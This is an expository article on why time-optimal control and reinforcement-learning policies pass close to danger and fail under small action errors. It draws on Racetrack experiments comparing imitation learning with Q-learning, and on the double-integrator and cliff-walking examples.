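# Robustness of time-optimal policies to small action errors

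## What are time-optimal policies and small action perturbations?

A time-optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that brings a system to its goal in the least possible time. Engineers want such policies for racing cars, drones and robot arms on production lines, and they usually compute them on a model of the system. That model often assumes that every action takes effect exactly as the policy gives it. Real machines are less exact. Tyres slip on a wet road, a motor delivers slightly less torque than commanded, and a neural network trained on an expert's driving sometimes picks a different action from the expert's. An action perturbation is any such difference between the action that should take effect and the one that does.

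Most single perturbations are harmless on a course with room to spare. But Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) compared several learned drivers on Racetrack, a grid racing game, in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, and argued that the quickest decisions lead very close to dangerous states, where even small divergences can be fatal.

### States, actions and time to goal

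The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a car on an empty track. An action is something the controller can do in that state. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state, which leaves only chance to determine each transition, so one can simulate the system run by run.

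To turn "as soon as possible" into mathematics, planners use the stochastic shortest path problem, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, describe and then extend. Every action has a cost, costs stop at the goal, and the value of a policy in a state is the total cost it incurs from there on average. If each step costs 1, that total is the expected number of steps to the goal. The lowest achievable number, J(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

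J(s) = min over a of [ 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ], where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

In words, the shortest expected time to the goal is one step plus the expected time remaining after the best action. When actions are executed perfectly, each has a single outcome, so the sum has only one term and the optimal action is the one that leads to the state fewest steps from the goal.

Unsafe states are those that count as failure, such as a collision or a robot on its side, and a person has to list them. In a racing problem, a crash ends the run, so no route to the goal passes through a crash.

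### The rules of Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game played on a square grid. The map has a start line, a goal line and walls. A state consists of the car's position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy), all whole numbers. At each step the driver chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 in each of the two dimensions, so there are nine possible actions. The acceleration adds to the velocity, and the new velocity adds to the position. For example, a car at (10, 4) with velocity (3, 0) that accelerates by (−1, 1) has velocity (2, 1) and lands on (12, 5).

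The car travels in a straight line between the two cells. It crashes if the new cell is a wall or lies off the map, or if its path crosses a wall, so a fast car cannot jump over a corner. The software checks the path by rounding evenly spaced points on it to the nearest cell. The driver wins by stopping on the goal line or driving through it, so there is no need to brake for the finish. If the path meets both the goal and a wall, whichever comes first decides the outcome.

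Researchers add chance to this. In the 2020 comparison, the road is wet, and with probability 10% the chosen acceleration does not take effect and the car keeps its current velocity. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) used the same rule with a failure probability of 20%, raised to 50% for a stress test. Deep statistical model checking uses many simulated runs to estimate a neural-network policy's chances of crashing and of reaching the goal. Both groups of experiments leave out traffic, fuel and changes in the weather, but they keep inertia. Velocity changes by at most one unit per step in each dimension, so a driver has to start slowing down well before a bend.

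### Unrecoverable states

Because of inertia, a car can be certain to crash before it touches anything. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres to stop. A state like this, in which failure has not yet happened but no sequence of actions can prevent it, is unrecoverable (the literature mostly writes "irrecoverable"). From a safe state, there is always an action that leads to another safe state, so failure can be avoided indefinitely.

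*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines unrecoverable states in nearly the same way. An engineer can say which states are unsafe, but must know how the system moves to say which are unrecoverable. The paper's example is a car that cannot stop before hitting a pedestrian even if it brakes at once. To detect every avoidable collision while it can still be avoided, a planner with an accurate model of the car needs to simulate no further ahead than the time the car takes to stop completely.

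In Racetrack, a car at speed v that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells before it stops. That is 3 cells from speed 3, 10 from speed 5 and 28 from speed 8. A car heading straight for a wall at speed 3 with no room to swerve can still stop if it has three free cells ahead, but with only two it is in an unrecoverable state. Gros and colleagues use the same distinction to classify single actions in their 2020 comparison. An optimal action lies on a crash-free route with the fewest steps, a fatal action makes a crash unavoidable, and a secure action is neither.

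Chance makes the boundary less clear, because on a wet road the car with three free cells can brake correctly and still crash. Kolobov and colleagues therefore define a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) adds a distinction that matters for learned drivers, between dead ends for every policy and dead ends for a particular policy. A policy that drives in circles is at a dead end from its first step, even though the car could reach the goal under a different policy.

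### Kinds of action perturbation

The wet road is one of the simplest perturbations, in which an action fails and the system continues as if the driver had done nothing. An error can also replace the chosen action with a random one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, does this deliberately. During training, Gros and colleagues' learner took a uniformly random acceleration with a probability that started at 1 and shrank towards 0.0001, and otherwise took the acceleration it rated best. At a probability of 10%, this disturbs about as many steps as their wet road does, but more severely, because a random draw can turn braking into acceleration, whereas a failed brake leaves the speed unchanged.

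When actions are continuous, as with steering angles and motor forces, an error usually shifts the command without replacing it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines the action that takes effect as (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the policy's action, b is the disturbance and α sets the disturbance's weight. Suppose a steering command can range from −1 to 1, the policy gives 0.5, and α is 0.1. The executed command then lies between 0.35 and 0.55. When α = 0, this reduces to the ordinary problem without disturbances.

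The perturbation b may be random, or it may be chosen by an imaginary adversary to do the most harm. Tessler and colleagues assume an adversary for both shifted and replaced commands. With replacement, the adversary takes over a step with probability α and performs the most damaging action available. They liken replacement to a sudden push and the constant shift to a steady force against the machine. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the general case, in which execution deviates from the intended policy within a set of possible deviations and the policy's score is its worst expected reward over that set. This score is a guarantee, because random disturbances drawn from the same set cannot do worse on average. They will often do far less damage, so a policy that looks hopeless against an adversary may work well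 enough on an ordinary wet road.

All of these are execution errors, in which the policy chose the right action but something went wrong afterwards. A policy error occurs earlier, when a learned policy chooses a different action from the one it was meant to copy. The distinction hardly matters for a single step. If a car fails to brake before a bend, its next state is the same whether the brakes slipped or the network didn't choose to brake. Over many steps, the distinction matters a good deal. Execution failures in Racetrack occur with the same probability in every state and for every driver, including the expert, so a planner given the failure rate can allow for it. Policy errors have no such fixed rate. A deterministic network will repeat its mistake every time the car returns to the same state, and its mistakes may cluster where training data were sparse. Both kinds of error can occur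 together, for example when a learned policy drives on a wet road.

A perturbation can be small because it is rare, meaning that it affects few steps, or because it is slight, meaning that the action that takes effect is close to the intended one. An adversary who takes over one step in ten causes rare but possibly large perturbations, while a steering command that is always off by a few per cent is perturbed slightly at every step. Perturbations on Racetrack's wet road are both rare and slight, since most actions succeed and a failure leaves the velocity at most one unit off in each dimension. Errors that are rare per step can still be common per run. If a driver needs 20 accelerations to reach the goal and each fails with probability 10%, the chance that all of them take effect is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. At a failure probability of 20%, it is about 1%. Most runs on a wet road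 therefore contain at least one error, so a policy has to cope with errors routinely.

Sensing errors and model errors are easy to confuse with action perturbations. A sensing error gives the policy the wrong state, so the policy may choose the right action for a state the system is not in. Racetrack rules this out by always giving the driver the exact position and speed. A model error means that the system behaves differently from the planner's description, for example because the car is heavier, the tyres are softer or the road has less grip. These errors persist, and they tend to push the system the same way at every step. Model errors and action perturbations overlap, though. Strictly speaking, a planner that assumes perfect execution on a wet road has the wrong model. Tessler and colleagues point out that a robot heavier than its model behaves much as if someone were pulling it back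 at each step, and they prove that planning against an adversary who sometimes replaces the action is a special case of planning against a family of possible models.

### Optimal for which model?

A policy is therefore time-optimal only with respect to a particular model. The car from the earlier example, heading for a wall at speed 3, can start to brake with three free cells left, or one step earlier, with six. Under perfect execution both plans are safe and differ only in how long they take, so a time-optimal policy brakes late whenever that saves a step. Now suppose each braking action fails with probability 10%. The late plan needs three successes in a row, so the car stops in time with probability 0.9³, about 73%. The early plan can tolerate some failures, and the car stops in time with probability 96%. At a failure rate of 20% the figures are 51% and 86%. A planner can account for this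 advantage of braking early only if its model includes the failure rate.

When the model includes action errors, expected time to the goal can stop being a useful measure. On a track with bends, a long enough string of failures makes any driver crash, so every policy that heads for the goal carries some risk of never arriving. Never arriving counts as infinite time, and any positive probability of it makes the expected time infinite, for careful and reckless drivers alike. Kolobov and colleagues offer two solutions. The first assigns a finite penalty to failure and minimises expected cost with that penalty included. This suits someone travelling to a concert, who loses only the price of a ticket by missing it. The penalty must also act as a cap on cost, at which the agent accepts the penalty and gives up, because otherwise a state with a small chance of success could have a higher expected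 cost than certain failure. The second solution maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. This suits climbers on Everest, who would not assign a finite penalty to their own deaths. Once the penalty for failure is high enough, both methods select the same policies.

The size of the crash penalty affects how much risk a policy takes to save time. The reinforcement learner in the 2020 comparison earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a crash, and each further step before either event reduced its value by 1%. With these values, a driver close to the goal benefits on average from saving one step if this raises the risk of a crash by less than roughly 0.7 percentage points. In their 2022 experiments, Gros and colleagues kept the crash penalty between 20 and 50 points because heavier penalties produced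 policies that stood still or drove in circles, and lighter ones produced policies that crashed quickly.

A policy fitted to one level of noise can be used at another. In a stress test, Gros and colleagues took a network trained at a 20% failure rate, ran it on a road with a 50% rate, and computed the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve there. The network came close to that optimum only near the goal line. The mismatch in noise cannot fully explain the shortfall, since on the same map the network already crashed more than half the time from many starting cells at 20%.

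The expert in the 2020 comparison was a version of A*, a classical search algorithm for shortest paths, and its model did not include such noise. It labelled each training state with an action that reaches the goal in the fewest steps if every acceleration takes effect. The drivers that learned by imitation therefore copied a policy that was optimal without noise, but half of the test settings included noise.

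## Why does the fastest route pass close to danger?

A planner that minimises time usually discards every plan that ends in a crash and ranks the rest by duration alone. It therefore accepts a plan that misses a wall by one centimetre as readily as one that misses it by ten metres, and picks whichever is quicker.

Choosing the fastest plan that avoids a crash is enough to push plans towards the wall. If a plan clears a wall by half a metre, and a small change could use some of that space to save time, the changed plan would be quicker and still avoid a crash, so the original was not the fastest. The fastest plan therefore has either no clearance left or clearance that can't be used to save time.

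### Trading clearance for time

Minimising distance has the same effect as minimising time. LaValle (2020), in *Shortest-Path Roadmaps*, notes that a robot's shortest paths tend to graze the corners of obstacles, which conflicts directly with methods that maximise clearance. Strictly speaking, there is no shortest path around a corner that avoids touching it, because any path that stays clear could be shortened by passing a little closer. Planners therefore allow contact with obstacles in the calculation, then move the finished path slightly outwards. This can add as little length as desired, so minimising length does not determine how much clearance to leave.

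Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s between two points 20 m apart, and halfway along, a wall sticks out 5 m beyond the straight line between them. The shortest path runs straight to the tip of the wall and then straight to the goal, and is 22.4 m long. If the robot passes the tip with clearance c, the path is 2√(100 + (5 + c)²) metres long. Half a metre of clearance adds 0.46 seconds, so a planner that minimizes only time leaves no clearance.

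Close to the tip, each centimetre of clearance adds about 9 mm to the path. This rate is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which the best result would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. It depends on how far the obstacle forces the route to bend. When the rate is zero, there is no reason to give up clearance. For example, if the wall ends 5 m short of the straight line, the straight line is the fastest route, and going closer to the tip would make the journey longer. This is an exception to LaValle's remark that a shorter path always exists. In the intermediate case where the wall ends exactly on the straight line, the fastest route touches the tip, but half a metre of clearance adds only 0.025 seconds.

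Racetrack counts time in whole steps, so moving one cell nearer to a wall often saves no time. Several routes then tie for fastest, some farther from the walls than others. An objective that counts only steps gives no reason to choose the ones farther away.

For anything with momentum, a crash becomes unavoidable some distance before the wall. A planner that rules out crashes therefore also rules out these unrecoverable states, even if nobody has listed them. A fast car can be right at the edge of these states while the wall is still 50 m away.

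### Full acceleration, then full braking

The simplest example is a car that starts at rest and must stop d metres ahead, with acceleration and braking limited to 1 metre per second squared. Suppose the trip takes T seconds. After t seconds, the car's speed is at most t metres per second because it started from rest, and at most T − t metres per second because it has only T − t seconds left to stop. Plotted against time, the highest speeds within both limits form a triangle with its peak at T/2. The triangle's area, T²/4, is the greatest distance the car can cover in T seconds. So d is at most T²/4, which means T is at least 2√d.

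To achieve this minimum, the car has to follow the triangle exactly, accelerating fully for √d seconds to the halfway point and then braking fully for another √d seconds. Over 100 m, it accelerates for 10 seconds, reaches 10 m/s at the 50 m mark, and brakes for 10 seconds.

Now suppose the driver switches to braking δ seconds late. The car's speed at the switch is √d + δ, and it has covered (√d + δ)²/2 metres. Braking takes the same distance again, so the car stops after

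(√d + δ)² = d + 2√d·δ + δ²

metres and overshoots by 2√d·δ + δ². For d = 100 m, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives an overshoot of 2.01 m. Roughly half of this is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the other half is the longer stopping distance of a car that is now slightly faster. The driver may notice the mistake immediately, but the plan already calls for full braking all the way to the goal, so no braking force is left to correct it. If there is a wall at the 100 m mark, the car hits it at about 2 m/s. Even without a wall, driving back takes 2.8 seconds, so a delay of a tenth of a second has lengthened a 20-second trip by 3 seconds.

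The opposite mistake does almost no harm. A driver who stops accelerating 0.1 seconds too early can coast for 0.2 seconds, brake fully, and still stop at the 100 m mark, only a thousandth of a second later than the fastest possible time. Weak brakes are as bad as braking late. If they deliver 10% less force than the plan assumes, the car overshoots by 5.6 m. A driver who plans on less than full braking has a reserve of braking force for such errors but arrives a little later.

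On Racetrack, the corresponding plan accelerates through speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then brakes back to 0. It covers 25 cells in 10 steps, which again is 2√d. If braking fails at speed v, the car goes v cells too far, so it overshoots by five cells if the first braking step fails and by one if the last does. The same arithmetic applies when a driver slows for a bend.

### The switching curve

Engineers call a system like this car a double integrator, because the control sets the acceleration, which adds up to velocity, which in turn adds up to position. The rule for when to switch has a compact form, which *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) gives as a known result. Let x be the position relative to the goal, negative before the car gets there, and let v be the velocity. Then define

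F(x, v) = x + sgn(v)·v²/2,

where sgn(v) is 1 for forward motion and −1 for backward motion. For a car moving forward, v²/2 is its stopping distance, so F is the point, measured from the goal, at which the car would stop if it braked fully from now on. A negative F means that it would stop short and can keep accelerating. A positive F means that it would overshoot. The states with F = 0 form the switching curve, from which full braking ends exactly at the goal. In the course notes *Time-optimal control*, a few lines of code turn this into a working controller: full force one way on one side of the curve, full force the other way on the other side.

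If there is a wall just behind the goal, the switching curve is also the edge of the unrecoverable states. A car with F above zero will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The fastest trip over 100 m reaches this edge at the halfway point, 50 m from the wall, and follows it for the remaining 10 seconds, so it has no safety margin for half of its duration. The driver who braked 0.1 seconds late crossed the edge during the delay, and F was 2.01 m by the time the brakes came on.

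The same construction works for more than cars on a straight road. *A bang-bang approach for time optimality* uses it for a robot that must follow a given path as quickly as possible. The method works backwards from the goal to trace the curve of states from which maximum deceleration brings the robot to the goal. When the robot's trajectory meets this curve, it can finish in the least time by switching to maximum deceleration.

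### Why the fastest control is all or nothing

This kind of control, which always uses the largest force available and only switches its direction, is called bang-bang control. The triangle argument proves that it is fastest for a car on a straight road. For harder problems, engineers use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that an optimal control must satisfy at every moment.

The principle assigns each part of the state a sensitivity, the rate at which the shortest remaining time changes as that part increases. For the car, let p be the sensitivity to position, q the sensitivity to velocity v, and u the acceleration. Position changes at rate v and velocity at rate u, and under the principle the driver must choose the u that minimizes p·v + q·u at each moment. Only the second term depends on u, and it is linear in u, so its minimum is at one end of the permitted range. The best choice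 is full acceleration when q is negative, meaning that more speed would shorten the remaining trip, and full braking when q is positive. Half force can be optimal only while q is exactly zero. In this problem p is constant and q changes at a constant rate, so q passes through zero at most once, and the car switches at most once.

Many machines also have a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which makes the pattern more complicated. *Time-Optimal Switching Surfaces for Triple Integrator under Full Box Constraints* (2026) describes the fastest motion under limits on jerk, acceleration, speed and position. This motion combines stretches at maximum jerk with "singular" stretches, in which jerk is below its limit, and produces the S-shaped speed curve familiar from industrial machines. Jerk falls to zero where the machine has already reached its highest permitted acceleration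 or speed, so the machine is still at one of its limits. There is still no complete and efficient solution, especially when the position limit applies, which is the case that matters most near a wall.

Time-optimal controls are also fragile because they leave the controller few quantities to adjust. Time-optimal bang-bang controls generally use the fewest switches that can reach the target (Olivier, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2017, *Redundancy implies robustness for bang-bang strategies*). With three state variables, the fastest solutions typically switch twice, at least over short stretches. The two switching times and the arrival time are just enough to satisfy three conditions at the target. The car must satisfy two conditions, the right position and zero speed, by adjusting the switching time and the arrival time. Once it has switched, only the arrival time is left to adjust, and that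 cannot in general correct both position and speed. Olivier and colleagues make such controls more robust by adding switches that the fastest plan doesn't need.

### Walking along a cliff

The plans discussed so far are computed from a model. A learner that starts without a model can arrive at the same kind of route, and the cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* shows when it does. Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes an adaptation called *Cliff Walking*. Its world is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right corner, and a cliff in the ten cells between them. The learner moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Every step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start.

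The shortest route, which takes 13 steps, goes up one cell, right along the edge of the cliff, and down to the goal. A route along the top row takes 17 steps.

In the textbook's experiment, two learning methods try this problem, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Both usually take the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 10% they pick one of the four moves at random, so that they keep exploring. After each step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new value, and they differ only in how they calculate it. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the new value is

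- for Q-learning, r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′;
- for SARSA, r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the learner actually takes next.

The name SARSA lists what goes into each update: state, action, reward, state, action.

Q-learning therefore rates each cell as if the learner would make the best moves from there onwards. A cell above the cliff is then worth minus the number of steps from it to the goal, and the danger of a random step down does not affect the rating. So Q-learning settles on the route along the edge, but the learner still makes random moves during learning and sometimes falls off.

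SARSA's estimates include the effect of random moves. The learner moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those moves are down, so above the cliff it falls about once in 40 moves. Each fall loses 100 points, which averages to about 2.5 points for each cell along the edge. Walking one row higher adds two steps to the route and loses two points, so the detour is worthwhile even if it avoids only one edge cell, and here it avoids ten. SARSA therefore learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid, and scores higher per run than Q-learning while both are exploring.

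The edge route has 11 cells from which one random move leads into the cliff: the start, where the move is to the right, and the ten cells above the drop. The chance of getting through all 11 without a fall is 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so the learner falls about 0.32 times for each time it reaches the goal. With a penalty of 100 points per fall, and ignoring steps wasted by random moves, a rough calculation gives a loss of about 45 points on the edge route. On the top route, only the start is one random move from the cliff, and the learner loses about 20 points.

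Each method's route is best under its own assumption about random actions. The edge route takes 13 steps and the top route 17, so SARSA's detour wastes four steps if no actions are random. When some are, the edge route's average total penalty is more than twice the top route's. If the exploration rate shrinks gradually to zero, both methods eventually take the edge route.

Q-learning's estimates leave out the learner's random moves because they assume that this exploration will eventually stop. Gymnasium also has a slippery version of the grid, switched off by default, in which the learner sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. These slips happen however well the learner chooses. Q-learning averages over them like any other chance event, so it too would keep away from the edge if slips were frequent enough. In the terms used for Racetrack, Q-learning can allow for execution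 errors, which the environment produces, but not for its own later departures from the policy it is learning.

### Counting errors in the plan

The cliff example suggests that the danger comes from minimising time under a model without action errors. Both learners in that example face the same rewards and the same pressure to be quick, and they differ only in whether their calculations include random actions. Gros and colleagues attribute the danger on Racetrack more broadly to the aim of minimising time.

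Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, reaches the same conclusion by a different method, using the example of a drunken spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The spider has a fixed time to get home and minimises effort instead of time, but the trade-off is the same, since the bridge is shorter and leaves less room for error. The bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes 4 units of time to cross. At the lower of the two noise levels Kappen considers, random swaying would carry an uncorrected spider about 0.06 units sideways during the crossing, which is less than the 0.1 units from the middle of the bridge to its edge. Noise then makes almost no difference, and the best plan is the shortest path. At the higher level, the sway is about 0.6 units and a spider on the bridge would almost certainly drown, so the best plan is to go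 around the lake.

The noise also changes the best detour, which without noise runs right along the shore. With strong noise, Kappen finds that the best position is far enough from the water that the spider is unlikely to stumble in. This distance follows from the penalty for falling in and the size of the sway, so the planner doesn't need a separate rule for it.

A planner that accounts correctly for errors will still go close to danger unless crashes are frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the time saved. On the cliff grid, the detour by the top row adds four steps and avoids ten risky cells, so it is worthwhile only when the rate of random moves exceeds about 1.5%. The penalty for falling matters as much as the error rate. If a fall carried the same one-point penalty as any other step and merely sent the learner back to the start, the edge would be the better route even at the textbook's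 rate of 10%, because falls would waste about two steps per successful run, while the top row would add four.

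## What did the Racetrack study of learned drivers find?

In 2020, Gros and colleagues compared five ways of training drivers to reach the goal as soon as possible without hitting a wall. Four of the methods learned from examples that the A* planner had labelled with a fastest action, and the fifth learned by trial and error. The driver trained by trial and error crashed least, although it chose a fastest action least often and took the most steps to finish.

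### How the drivers learned

All the drivers raced on one small map. Each received the state as 15 numbers, which were the car's position and velocity, the distance to a wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal.

A* labelled six data sets of about 100,000 entries each to train the imitators. One samples positions and velocities evenly from the whole map. Three contain the planner's complete routes to the goal, starting from the start line, from rest anywhere on the map, or from anywhere at a random velocity. The last two handle ties, because several actions are often equally fast. One keeps every optimal action for a state, and the other keeps only states with a single optimal action. In the first four sets, each state has one label, and the planner's objective does not favour the tied action that leaves more room.

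Passive imitation fits a model to such a data set once. For this, Gros and colleagues used two linear methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For active imitation, they used the same network with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger starts from a passively trained network and lets it drive. A* then labels every state the network reaches, and the network trains again on the enlarged data set. Over 20 rounds, this added another 100,000 labelled states, many of which the planner would never have entered.

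The trial-and-error learner used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates in the cliff-walking example with a neural network. The network was the same size as the imitators'. It learned from the goal reward and crash penalty described earlier. The researchers also tried penalizing every step, as the planner's objective does, but training went very badly. Without that penalty, only the 1% discount for each step of delay encouraged the driver to finish quickly. They trained this driver in four modes, which combined two starting positions (the start line or anywhere on the map) with two road conditions (dry or wet).

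The published results show the best version tested for each method, chosen from 120 saved versions of the passive network, 120 of the DAgger network, 12 linear models and 8 Q-learning networks. Choosing from a larger pool favours the imitators, so this selection is unlikely to explain why they performed worse than Q-learning.

### Who reached the goal

Each driver made 10,000 test runs in each of six settings, and all drivers used the same starting states. A run that lasted 1,000 steps without a result counted as a timeout. The researchers excluded runs that began on the start line at a random velocity, because most of those cars are already certain to crash. *Tracking the Race*, the first author's master's thesis (Gros, 2021), gives the exact percentages of successful runs.

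| Start | Road | Q-learning | DAgger | Passive network | Logistic regression | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, at rest | dry | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start line, at rest | wet | 99.3 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 51.2 | 40.2 |
| Anywhere, at rest | dry | 100 | 92.4 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 24.3 |
| Anywhere, at rest | wet | 99.3 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 22.9 |
| Anywhere, moving | dry | 65.1 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |
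| Anywhere, moving | wet | 60.1 | 45.0 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 15.6 |

With 10,000 runs, chance in the tests shifts these percentages by about one point at most. Chance in training could shift them more, because a network retrained from a different random start can drive quite differently.

From the start line on a dry road, every driver reached the goal in every run, so even the linear models had copied the planner well enough to follow a route when accelerations never failed. The wet road differs only in that accelerations sometimes fail. There, Q-learning lost fewer than 1% of its runs, DAgger lost 36%, and the passive network lost 52%.

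Other runs started with the car at rest elsewhere on the dry map. Accelerations never fail on this map, and a car at rest has no speed that could make a crash unavoidable, so a faultless driver would win every run. The passive network still crashed in 43% of them, entirely because it chose worse actions than the planner would have in some states.

The rows for moving cars are harder to interpret because some of those cars start in unrecoverable states. Q-learning's 65% success rate on the dry road shows that at least 65% of the starts are winnable, but the true share may be higher.

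The Q-learning driver was safer but slower, averaging more steps per successful run than any other driver, including the linear models. In the random-start settings, part of this difference arises because drivers that crash on long or awkward routes have those runs left out of their averages. On the dry road from the start line no driver crashed, so the comparison is fair, and in the example plotted there the Q-learning driver's path strayed furthest from the planner's.

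### Optimal, secure and fatal actions

Gros and colleagues also looked at single decisions on the dry road. They sorted each one into the classes defined earlier: optimal, fatal (a crash becomes unavoidable) or secure (slower, but the car can still recover). These are the shares for the three neural-network drivers, in per cent:

| Start | Driver | Optimal | Secure | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
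| Start line, at rest | Q-learning | 77.9 | 18.55 | 3.55 |
| | DAgger | 92.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| | Passive network | 98.85 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Anywhere, at rest | Q-learning | 70.6 | 28.05 | 1.35 |
| | DAgger | 84.9 | 9.25 | 5.85 |
| | Passive network | 95.65 | 3.7 | 0.65 |
| Anywhere, moving | Q-learning | 67.85 | 26.2 | 5.95 |
| | DAgger | 84.95 | 6.95 | 8.1 |
| | Passive network | 95.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

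The passive network agreed with the planner most often and made the fewest fatal choices, yet it crashed far more than the DAgger and Q-learning drivers. Gros and colleagues suggest that those two avoid states in which they might make a fatal decision, even when passing through them would get them to the goal sooner. The passive network follows the planner into states where one wrong action ends the run.

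The numbers fit this reading, but the rates of fatal choices don't match the results of the runs. On a dry road, a fatal action always ends in a crash. The Q-learning driver won all its runs from the start line, so its 3.55% of fatal choices cannot come from those runs. The passive network's rate of 0.65% is too low for its losses. It lost 42.9% of its runs from rest at random positions, and every lost run contains at least one fatal choice. At a rate of 0.65%, its runs would have had to last at least 66 steps on average, but successful runs took fewer than 25.

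The most likely explanation is that the researchers classified actions in a different sample of states from those each driver reached on its own. They may also have used different saved versions of the drivers in the two tests. If the first explanation is right, the Q-learning driver had weak spots but rarely reached them, while the passive network had fewer but reached them often. The authors propose a similar explanation.

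But it leaves open why the Q-learning driver stays away from the states where it errs. "Avoid" suggests that the driver learned to stay away because it errs there. But a trial-and-error learner gets most of its practice in the states it visits, so the driver may instead err in these states because it seldom goes there. In one of Gros's later training runs from the start line, the car passed a position in the far corner of the map only four times. That network still found its way to the goal from there, so little practice doesn't always lead to bad driving.

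Standard Q-learning also doesn't account for its own future mistakes, as the cliff example showed. It has a reason to keep clear of walls only if it trained on a wet road, where accelerations can fail. A direct test of the authors' interpretation would measure how far each driver stays from walls and unrecoverable states. The 2020 paper reports plotted routes and step counts instead.

### Was it the planner's routes or the copying?

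A passive network on the wet road can crash for two reasons. The planner's route may leave so little room that one failed acceleration makes a crash unavoidable, even for a perfect copy of the planner. Or the car may still be able to recover after the failure, but the network selects a bad action because its training data included few similar examples.

Running A* on the wet road, replanning after each failure, would distinguish these explanations, because A* makes no policy errors. Gros and colleagues plot its routes only without noise and give no success rate for it on the wet road. They note that A* earns a higher total reward than the learners because it finishes faster, but they are describing A* when all its actions take effect. An exact copy of A* could do much worse on the wet road. In the earlier example of braking for a wall, the late plan fails 27% of the time on such a road. It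 is unknown how often the actual map creates such situations.

DAgger copied the same expert as the passive network but crashed less in every setting where either of them crashed, so the planner's labels cannot fully explain the passive network's crashes. From rest at random positions on the dry road, DAgger's losses were 8%, compared with 43% for the passive network. DAgger also had twice as many labelled examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report the same ordering in a more realistic task. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, interactive imitation, in which the expert responds to the learner's own driving, outperformed traditional imitation in experiments that covered both simulation and scaled race cars.

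The gap between DAgger and Q-learning is harder to interpret because the two differ in almost everything except the size of the network. The Q-learning reward weighs crashes against lost time, while the planner's objective does not. Q-learning also learned from its own practice runs, as many as 100,000, and random exploration took it to many states off the fastest route. In two of its four training modes it practised on the wet road, while the planner's labels assume a dry one. Any of these differences could have made the Q-learning driver slower and safer, regardless of any flaws in imitation.

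### Later Racetrack experiments

Gros removed one of these differences in a later chapter of the thesis. Using the same algorithm and reward throughout, he trained the Q-learning driver in each of the four modes on a map called Barto-small and tested each version in all four. In the test on a wet road from the start line, the driver trained from the start line on a dry road won 80.9% of its runs and crashed in 19.1%. Training from the start line on a wet road, where accelerations can fail, raised wins to 99.1% and cut crashes to 0.4%.

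The best Q-learning driver in the 2020 comparison won 99.3% of the time in this setting, so it had almost certainly trained on a wet road, unlike the expert that the imitators copied. It led DAgger by 35 percentage points. In the later experiment, training on a dry road lowered Q-learning's win rate by 18 points, which suggests that exposure to noise accounts for roughly half the lead. The rest must come from the reward, the exploration, the data or imitation itself, and no Racetrack experiment in the thesis separates these causes. These results are also for individual trained networks, and Gros found elsewhere in the thesis that the random seed strongly affects training.

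Training on the wet road helped less when the driver started from random positions. A driver trained that way crashed in 10.8% of wet runs from the start line, compared with 18.3% for one trained from random positions on the dry road. The most careful driver, trained on the wet road from the start line, almost never crashed when Gros started it elsewhere on the map, but about 4% of its wet runs there timed out before it reached the goal.

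In the thesis, Gros also varied the crash penalty from 100 points down to zero, while keeping the goal reward at 100, and trained six networks at each value. As the penalty shrank, successful runs generally took fewer steps and the policies took more risks. On Barto-small, penalties between 20 and 30 points gave the best balance between speed and risk. With much heavier penalties, several networks that trained from the start line never learned to reach the goal.

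He found a similar conflict when he varied the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. A factor of 0.95 gave the most wins on Barto-small, while 0.8, which favors earlier rewards more strongly, gave the fewest steps. All these drivers learned without an expert, so the trade-off between speed and safety is not unique to imitation learning.

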